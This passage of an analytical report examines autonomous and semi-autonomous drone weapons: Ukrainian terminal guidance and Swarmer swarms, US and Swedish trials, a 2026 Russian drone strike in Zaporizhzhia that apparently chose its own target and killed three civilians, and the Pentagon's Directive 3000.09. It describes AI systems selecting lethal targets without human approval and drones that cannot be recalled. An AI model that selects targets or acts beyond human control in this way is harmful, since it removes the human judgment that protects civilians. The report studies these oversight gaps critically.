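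The operator still searches for the target, identifies it, marks it on the screen and decides to attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, noted that people also have to retrain the software for new environments. A drone used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas no person had chosen a target for the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Terminal guidance has also spread because it is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module from $150 and says it makes hits two to five times as frequent while adding 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. If a drone costs 20 percent more and hits twice as often, each hit costs 40 percent less. A fivefold gain is possible only for drones that hit at most one time in five without the module. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, gave a lower estimate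 in 2024. GZERO Media reports that he put the usual hit rate at 30 to 50 percent and thought AI might raise it to 80 percent, or 1.6 to 2.7 times as many hits.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry did not give the totals. The increase does not show that the software became more accurate, because flying more of these drones also produces more hits.

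The ministry had just tested modules from seven companies. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) describes the rules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

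That is a fairly lenient test. If a drone hits with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A drone that hits 50 percent of the time therefore passes 50 percent of the time, and one that hits 75 percent of the time passes 84 percent of the time. If all seven hit at the higher rate, about six would be expected to pass. The result fits a hit rate of around 75 percent, but with so few attempts the real rates could be much higher or lower.

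The drones in this test may have done slightly more than ordinary terminal guidance. According to the ministry's statement, they had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle, which suggests that the software detected it without a person marking it first. A single moving vehicle on a test range is easy to detect, but over a road with several vehicles, the same function could end up choosing between them. The ministry said that a human decides on the use of the technology, and РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that soldiers will decide whether to use it on each mission, which is a weaker form of control than choosing what it attacks.

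Such weapons are now plentiful. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet has an optical system for detecting, tracking and attacking targets autonomously. This capability doesn't show how often a person picked the target, but the number of Hornets used is much better evidence of mass production than the Switchblade was in 2018.

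Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the American drone software company Auterion, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes had used automatic target recognition. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of the article, reports that a representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on this. Auterion's drones in Ukraine attack one at a time, so these strikes provide no evidence about cooperation.

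### Swarmer's groups of three

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal (2025) drew wide attention to an exception. Its report describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and "decided among themselves exactly when to strike" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*). The drones ran software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2025), units had used the software for over a year, first to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure. Military analysts told the newspaper that this was the first documented routine use of swarm technology in combat.

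One officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times in the past year. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that most missions used three drones, some used as many as eight, and tests used up to 25. The company was preparing a test with 100.

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the newspaper's report, describes a typical mission. One drone searches, and two bombers can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets a zone in which the group looks for enemy positions. Once there is a target, the software schedules each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, remaining battery power and remaining bombs. For example, a bomber that is close to the target but nearly out of power might go first so that it can still fly home. The bombers keep attacking until the software detects that they have destroyed the target.

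This is real task allocation between armed drones, which in the mid-2010s existed only in simulation, but the conditions make it fairly easy. Two bombers with one target can attack in only two orders, while the seven bombers of an eight-drone group could attack in 5,040. If the target is a trench, it doesn't move, so the bombers can find it from its position on a map. The bombers are also reusable, so one that attacks the wrong place loses some bombs but can still attack the right one, whereas a LOCAAS would have been destroyed in the first attack.

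The accounts differ on whether the operator orders each strike. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the searcher sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator orders each strike. Mezha reported that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the operator sends the drones a search area at the start of the mission, with a command to attack the target when they detect it. The searcher then finds the target, and the bombers attack.

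On the first account, Swarmer's drones are semi-autonomous weapons that divide up a task a person has given them. On the second, they may be autonomous weapons, depending on what the operator knew beforehand. If a reconnaissance crew had already found a particular trench, an operator who orders an attack on it "on detection" has chosen the target. If the order covers any enemy position in the area, the software chooses the target. Both accounts could be accurate for different missions, and a chief executive has a commercial reason to describe the more autonomous version.

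*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator can transmit to the group by radio only once a minute, which makes jamming harder. If the same limit applies to an order to abort, the operator may have to wait most of a minute to send it while the bombers keep attacking.

According to The Gaze, a group mission with three drones needs an operator, a planner and a navigator, while three ordinary drones would need nine people. The saving is modest because the group still needs one person per drone. The Gaze also reports that experts consider the level of autonomy relatively low.

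### Trials in which a person chose the target

Auterion has shown larger groups in the United States than it has used in Ukraine. In a live-fire test in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator sent three armed drones against three inflatable tanks at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026).

In an article published in August, a Bloomberg reporter described watching a demonstration with a real tank. Five small quadcopters took off from a field in Maryland and flew in a V. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera, selected five points on the tank and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. If the tank had moved, they would have followed it.

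The operator searched for the target, identified it, selected it and decided where each strike should land. Software did the rest. The operator had marked the points on one drone's picture, so the software had to convert them into aiming points for all five drones, each of which saw the tank from a slightly different position. But the drones were flying side by side towards the only tank in an open field, so they could hardly confuse it with another.

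The recognition software has had a harder task in the trials of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. In June 2026 drones from several companies had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, but human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert.

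The software made two errors here, since the pickups were the wrong kind of vehicle and in the wrong place. A rule against the drones proposing targets outside the area would have excluded these pickups, but not an identical one parked inside it.

The official described people in these trials as being "on the loop", because drones may detect and attack a target autonomously, but also said that a commander confirms the choice of target. If the attack cannot go ahead without that confirmation, Human Rights Watch's definitions would put the commander *in* the loop. Had the commanders been too busy to respond, drones that needed confirmation would not have attacked the pickups, whereas drones that were only supervised could have. The official also said that the Pentagon had not yet found one company that could do everything it needed and planned to combine the work of several. This suggests that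 combining the technology is harder than Russell's "just" implied eleven years earlier.

DARPA's RACER programme extended the search to ground vehicles. RACER was meant to make robots drive themselves across rough country, as DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) explains, and the search was a new use for them. On 15 October 2026, at Fort Knox in Kentucky, an operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and sent four vehicles to investigate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, one vehicle scouted ahead while the others waited. After it found a possible target, others moved up to cover it, a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to assess the result.

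The vehicles drove, detected targets and tracked them by themselves. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The operator received each detection as an image cropped from the robot's view, according to OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. Cropping makes a vehicle easier to recognise on a small screen, but a tight crop can cut out a bus parked beside it, so an operator who has to judge the danger to civilians also needs the wider view.

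RACER covered more of the mission in one sequence than Auterion's demonstration did, including the search and the assessment. It also used real sensors on real objects, which were missing from CODE's reported results. The public descriptions do not establish whether the vehicle credited with the shot had to find the target again with its own sensors or received a position from the scout. Three of the vehicles carried a drone that could have been sent to look or attack, but the accounts describe this only as a possibility. Gregory said the team had previously tested separate parts and integrations at the companies' own sites, and another trial, with soldiers, was due in December.

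### One drone that chose for itself

In January 2026, BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, and Scaleout, a Swedish AI company, let a single drone choose its target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. Within those limits, it searched, located the objects it detected, and ranked them. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

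The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People set the parameters and pressed a button to start. A pilot stood by but did not have to intervene, and the drone needed neither the pilot's approval nor a communication link. People had chosen a kind of target and a place, but the software selected the specific object, so in this trial the drone worked as an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the ICRC's, despite the standby pilot.

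The Swedish drone completed the fullest sequence of any single aircraft in the recent trials, but LOCAAS had already done much of it in 2003. The Swedish drone also compared several objects and picked the most important, using what Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* calls "mission requirements and real-time environmental data". A start-up did this with a small drone and modest funds, including €100,000 from NATO's technology accelerator, while LOCAAS had a $32.9 million contract. For a single aircraft, this supports Russell's view that the parts only had to be combined.

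Ranking software always puts some object first, even if the area contains only a tractor, a van and a bus, and only a separate minimum standard for attacking will stop the drone. The trial could not reveal this weakness because a real military vehicle was on the range. The important test is therefore a flight over an area with no valid target. One successful mission is also very weak evidence of reliability.

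### Eighteen drones in Germany and two hundred on Chinese television

On 12 November 2026, the US Army launched a larger group, of 18 drones, from a ground robot at Grafenwöhr, a training area in Germany. The drones made what the Army called an autonomous attack on a practice target. 24 Канал's *18 дронов из одного робота* reports that the Army did not disclose how it had divided the work between the operator and the software. GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the drones exchanged information or each carried out a task prepared in advance.

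The trial shows that one robot can launch 18 attack drones without soldiers at the launch site. It doesn't establish that the drones were a swarm. All 18 attacked one target, so they didn't need to divide targets among themselves, and if the target was stationary, each drone could have flown to a stored position. Another drone had dropped a smoke charge in the target area before the attack. If the smoke hid the target from the attack drones' cameras, that explanation becomes more likely, but the Army has not said what the smoke was for.

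In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed more than 200 fixed-wing drones that it said a single soldier controlled. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said that an algorithm let the drones plan their own flight paths when jammed. Hindustan Times notes that nobody outside China has verified these claims.

If the claim is accurate, the group was about twice the size of the group in the Perdix test, and one soldier directed more real aircraft than the OFFSET commander, who had 130. It would also show that a large group can keep flying usefully under jamming, which neither of those tests established. That would be a considerable achievement in group flight and navigation, but it would not show that the drones could recognise a target, agree about it or choose which of them should attack. The soldier may also have relied on ground crews, as the Naval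 Postgraduate School's two operators did.

### Which searcher and hunter functions have worked together

The table compares who performed each step. "Undisclosed" means that the organisers have not made the division of work public.

| Case | Search | Choice of target | Allocation | Attack | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, in combat | One drone, in a zone set by the operator | Operator, or software under an advance order | Software | Bombers | Software |
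| Auterion, Maryland | Operator, through a drone's camera | Operator | Operator set five points for five drones | Drones, with chalk | Not part of the demonstration |
| BAE and Scaleout | One drone, on a human-drawn map | Software, by human-set priorities | None needed | The same drone | Undisclosed |
| RACER | Ground vehicles | Operator | Undisclosed | Simulated rocket | Another vehicle moved up to look |
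| Grafenwöhr | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 18 drones | Undisclosed |

Swarmer's groups come closest to the searcher and hunter arrangement. A searcher finds a target and passes it to other drones, the software determines which drones attack and when, and the group checks whether to continue. Soldiers have used this repeatedly in combat, which makes it stronger evidence than any of the demonstrations. This use began before July 2025, so cooperative attacks arrived within ten years of the open letter. Whether those attacks were autonomous depends on which account of the operator's role is right.

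Other armies have tried similar combinations. In December 2025 the German armed forces used AI-based software to link reconnaissance drones and attack drones at the Altmark training area, and the attack drones flew into their targets without explosives, according to 24 часа's *В Германия направиха успешно изпитание на рояк от дронове, базиран на AI*. More than ten companies took part. The trial linked different types of aircraft from different makers, which is harder than linking identical drones, but the article does not explain who chose the targets. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes swarms that picked out targets among woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. Woodland is a much better test of searching than an open field, but the claim means little without the number of targets the drones missed or misidentified.

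The evidence is weakest on renewed identification, which is harder when a vehicle moves between the searcher's report and the hunter's arrival. A trench stays where the searcher saw it, and Auterion's drones had the tank in view from the start. Ukraine's September test involved a moving vehicle, but a single drone carried out the whole task. None of these trials has produced a public count of how often a hunter attacked the vehicle the searcher had reported, attacked a different one, or correctly gave up.

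## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that software had chosen the drone's target. The published evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the best-known earlier reports of drones choosing their own targets, but it does not show that the drones in this attack cooperated.

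### What happened on 6 July

Most of the public information comes from an investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August. According to Hindustan Times' account of it, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. They had no radio link to the drones. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it was trained to recognise. The drone missed and blew up against an apartment building where people had taken shelter. Three people died of their injuries: Roman Karpiy, 48, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

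That evening, an early report by RBC-Ukraine, *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі* (2026), cited the regional governor's count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. It placed the hit on the grounds of the petrol station and mentioned only a "kamikaze drone", without describing how the drone had found its target. The death toll later rose to three, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*

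The drone was a Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood before the Russian state paid for mass production, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian specialists had described an autonomous version before the deaths in this attack. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was deploying it in large numbers. The report included a picture from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister. Beskrestnov had found a Molniya with "only a camera and a computer" and no control antenna, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. These early reports make it less likely that Ukrainian officials invented the explanation after the deaths.

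### How the investigators knew

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that none of the drones in the group transmitted radio signals, and that they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. A pilot who steers by camera needs the drone to send pictures back, so a drone that transmits no radio signals cannot be piloted this way by radio. Russian forces also fly drones by fibre-optic cable, which needs no radio signals, but those drones trail the cable, and the press accounts do not mention one.

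The missing radio link shows that nobody was steering, but it doesn't show that software chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could follow a programmed route. A petrol station doesn't move, so someone could have programmed in the position of its propane tanks before launch. In that case a person would have selected the target, as with a cruise missile.

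The contents of the drone's onboard computer are evidence against this explanation. The computer, a small Nvidia Jetson Orin that sells from $249, was not encrypted. Specialists found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which types of object the software was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The drone would have had little use for a list of target types if it were only flying to a stored position.

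Even so, the list shows what the software was capable of, which doesn't establish what it did on this flight. The accounts call the propane tanks only the "likely" or "probable" target. A log of what the camera detected and what the software then steered towards could settle the question, but the accounts describe only images and code.

It is also uncertain which drone's computer the specialists read. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials said it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but also notes that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Rzeczpospolita reports that the two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Conclusions about the fatal drone may therefore rest partly on the fact that it was the same model as those two and was flown in the same way over the same city. That inference is reasonable, but Russia was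 still testing these weapons and may have loaded different software on different days.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from officials and experts in Ukraine, a party to the war, but the reporters photographed the computers and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the computer the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomy. She said that if the findings hold up, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, condemned the strike in September, but Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* quotes him as responding to "reports", not to a UN finding.

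Almost certainly, then, no one steered the drone in its last moments, and software probably picked the object. If so, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the ICRC's.

### What went wrong, and what a person could have prevented

People chose the *area*, so a human in the loop would not have prevented that decision. Sending drones to a petrol station in the city does not look like a navigation error, because UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) quotes the governor as saying that Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since that morning.

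The choice of target may not have been a software error. If the developers trained the software to find propane tanks and it found some, the recognition worked as they intended. An operator watching the video could have noticed people nearby and refused to attack, but an operator with orders to hit petrol stations might have chosen the same tanks. A direct hit on the tanks could have killed more people than the miss did.

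The drone's *aim* clearly failed. The guidance may have been inaccurate, or the drone may have failed to avoid a building that stood between it and the tanks. Human approval of the target would not have prevented either failure, because with terminal guidance the software still flies the last stretch. A pilot steering all the way might have avoided the wall if jamming had left a usable video feed, though piloted drones often miss their targets too.

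Finally, nobody could call the drone back. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 14-kilometre flight takes more than eight minutes, long enough for people to arrive at a petrol station or take shelter beside a wall. With a working link, someone who was watching and wanted to stop the attack could have broken it off. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, but they have decided where it should land.

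A human in the loop would therefore have saved these three people only by looking at the scene and deciding not to attack, so the strike is poor evidence of how often recognition software mistakes civilians for soldiers. It is better evidence that an army willing to attack civilian sites can now do so without a pilot or a radio link for each drone.

### Six drones, but probably not a swarm

The drones' radio silence rules out cooperation by radio, but drones can also coordinate by watching one another, as another Russian drone, the V2U, may do. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays Beskrestnov's account of seven V2Us that attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they formed a circle before diving at vehicles and people, and that colours on their wings helped them recognise each other. Calibre Defence's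 *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes such markings on only one of the seven. CSIS accepts the markings as a sign of swarm-like coordination, but Long War Journal reports that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address the question.

The accounts of 6 July don't mention any such markings, or drones dividing targets among themselves or taking over from one another. Six drones launched close together on the same route will form a group without any cooperation. If they all run the same software and have no information about each other's targets, they may all dive at the same tank. Evidence of a swarm would be, for example, drones spreading out over several targets and a surviving drone attacking the target of a lost one.

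Each drone apparently carried its own camera, computer and warhead and looked for its own target, as LOCAAS did, so the drones did not divide searching and hunting among themselves either. The search was far smaller than the one planned for LOCAAS, because people had supplied the site and the software only had to pick out an object there. The strike was probably a case of autonomous search and strike, but there is no evidence that the drones formed a searcher-hunter swarm.

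In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a plan for a cooperative swarm in which a large combat drone would direct up to ten small ones, also called Molniya, and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded the system, and its contacts in the Ukrainian military had not confirmed any use of it.

### Libya in 2020 and Bakhmut in 2024

Before 2026, the most cited example of an autonomous attack on people involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote in a March 2021 report that remotely flown drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

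Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* treats this as the first documented use of an autonomous weapon in a military operation. The panel's wording supports a weaker claim, because the panel described how the weapons were programmed but did not identify a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone it had killed that way. STM, the manufacturer, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

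The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, notes that someone recovered one of the drones and lists autonomous targeting among the model's capabilities. This evidence cannot settle the dispute, because an operator can also choose a Kargu-2's target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, had a dated strike, named victims, drones with no equipment for an operator to use, and software they could read.

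The Libyan case would have been easier to prove in one respect, because stored coordinates can take a drone to a petrol station but not to a fleeing lorry. Proof that a Kargu-2 hit a moving vehicle with no link to an operator and no target selected beforehand would have left little doubt, but the panel published none.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack about two years earlier in which ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. He was well placed to know, but he has a commercial interest in the technology. If he is right, drones were finding and killing people inside a chosen area by 2024, within ten years of the open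 letter. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the drones a swarm, but ten drones hitting one field could equally be a mass attack.

### Telling the two kinds of weapon apart

Hindustan Times observes that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one with terminal guidance. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. This matters for the treaty talks in Geneva because, if governments agreed to ban one and allow the other, they would need a way to tell which one an army was using.

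Inspecting the hardware would not be enough. A missing antenna is informative, but finding one proves little. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes an updated Molniya with a modem that lets drones relay signals for one another and people control them in real time. This drone could still choose its own target if its crew loaded the right software. Inspectors could examine the software too, but the crew could replace it before the next flight.

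A treaty body would also struggle to tell from video alone whether software or a human operator guided an attack. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, said its Lancet loitering munition had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human operator.

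The remaining evidence is the wreckage, which investigators can examine only after a strike, and only if enough of it survives. If the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer had been encrypted, they would still have known that the antennas were missing, but they would not have had the list of target types. Without that list, they would have had much less reason to reject the explanation that the drone was flying to a stored position.

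Restricting the hardware would be difficult because it is an ordinary commercial product. Nvidia sells the Jetson to students and start-ups. It does not sell the device in Russia, but buyers there can get it from resellers. Hindustan Times adds that neither of the two main international export-control arrangements covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

### Who is responsible

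Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and does not fit weapons that select their own targets. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a summary by the Dutch research institute where he works, calls this an enforcement gap. The gap looks narrower in Zaporizhzhia than his argument suggests, because people picked a petrol station in a city, trained software to attack propane tanks, and launched drones they could not recall. Those decisions can be judged under international law whatever the software did in the last few seconds.

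The gap would be wider if a crew had good reason to think an area contained only military vehicles, and the software then attacked a school bus. No one would have intended that attack, and the cause might be training pictures the crew had never seen. Aviv Bar Zohar, in *Автономні дрони*, therefore argues that investigators should look beyond the soldier who launched the drone and also ask who approved the weapon, who set the limits of the mission and what the manufacturer knew about the weapon's weaknesses.

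Bar Zohar wants autonomous weapons to keep records that let investigators find the last meaningful human decision and compare what the weapon did with what it was allowed to do. This is harder for an expendable drone without a radio link, which cannot transmit its record and may destroy it on impact. The unit that launches the drone would have to keep a copy of the mission area, the target list and the software version. Russia holds any such files for the strike of 6 July.

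## Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

Mission records help investigators only after a strike. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons before troops receive them, and governments have been discussing international rules in Geneva since 2014. A group of searcher and hunter drones is hard to fit into either framework because the drones share the work of selecting and attacking a target.

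### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Pentagon replaced it with a revised version in January 2023, partly because its rules require it to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, called the revision "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The old version had left people unsure how to start a review, Breaking Defense reported, and the new one set out the steps.

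The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand, so a commander who sends a swarm into a valley for an hour might satisfy the rule without seeing a single target. The flexibility makes sense, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles can't work like one hunting parked tanks. But it also makes the rule hard to break, because the rule sets no minimum level of judgment.

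The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended, or else break off or request input from an operator. Tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and testers must check the software again after changes. The U.S. Department of Defense set no maximum failure rate in the directive. It made an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability, and noted that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

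An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, when they examine the design and test plans. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding, when they examine the test results, training and the legal review.

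Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects
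- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

The Patriot missile system has already killed allied airmen. In its automatic mode, it appears to fit the exemption for protecting bases, so the review would not cover it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements. A law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

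### Applying the directive to searchers and hunters

If the Army wants four searchers and six hunters to look for missile launchers, the review has to treat all ten aircraft as one weapon system. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, and the searchers have no warheads. It defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which the searchers do, while the hunters attack. An official who reviewed each aircraft separately could find that none of them both selects and attacks targets, and reach the absurd conclusion that the group contains no autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

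If an operator selects every target and the software has no other mode, the group is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. CODE's software could either wait for a commander's approval or carry out its plan at once. An armed version that could choose targets in the second mode would therefore need the review, even if commanders normally left that mode off.

A failed *handover*, in which the hunter attacks a launcher that nobody selected, is a stranger case. The directive classifies a weapon by what it is "intended" to attack, so the group would probably remain semi-autonomous on paper. The mistake would count as an "unintended engagement", which testers are supposed to make acceptably rare. They can measure how often it happens only if their tests include a second launcher of the same model.

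*Task allocation* fits the directive more easily, because software may choose which hunter to send once an operator has selected the targets. Testing it is difficult, because unplanned group behaviour tends to arise during allocation. The emergent-behaviour analysis should catch cases like Cheney and King's simulated aircraft, which confirmed their own finds. The directive does not specify how much analysis is enough.

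The limits on area and time apply during the *attack*. A hunter that can't finish within them must stop or get new instructions. In a denied environment it can only stop, because nobody can answer a request for them.

Later changes may be the largest burden. The directive calls for extra testing of new operating states at the discretion of the Pentagon's director of operational testing. If each drone has five possible states, each added drone multiplies the number of combinations by five. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, expected countermeasures, surroundings or intended targets also requires a new senior review. Testers must also confirm that people can reprogram the software quickly, even though each correction makes the earlier recognition trials less relevant.

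The definition of fielding leaves out tests, exercises and experiments, so the Army could fly the swarm in trials without the second approval. It would need that approval to send even a prototype into combat, because operational use counts as fielding. The exemption for protecting other drones requires an operator who can intervene, so it would not cover a group that has lost its link, even if a hunter's attack on an air-defence battery counts as protecting the others.

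### Whether the Pentagon does what its rules require

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way Directive 3000.09 is. But the directive does require monitoring, so the three "don't know" answers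 are a bad sign if any of those projects were weapons it covers.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds. The office helps set standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

### The update ordered in June 2026

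The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making more use of commercial AI. The policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

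The paragraph that orders the update mentions the chain of command but not human judgment. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a swarm that has lost its link, so on a strict reading it isn't controllable while out of contact. Officials who want such a swarm could reply that no correction was needed during that time, but without monitoring they couldn't know.

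A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the Pentagon would prevent harm if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. In his letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned of friendly fire and of civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing a host country's civilians, so that the host restricts American bases or flights. A swarm makes this danger worse, because a decoy that fools one searcher can send several hunters to the same place. Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helps run the Pentagon's fleet-control contest, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Nobody outside the Pentagon had seen an update to the directive, so he was objecting to what one might do.

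The deadline was 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule. No updated version was public by early December, so it is unknown whether the approvals, testing requirements or wording on human judgment will change. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees could have received a notice that the public has not seen.

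Other documents suggest that the Pentagon wants more freedom and speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, in a targeting doctrine revised in April, the Pentagon foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and possibly "completely autonomous systems" later. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September Hegseth ordered work towards a command for autonomous warfare and a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

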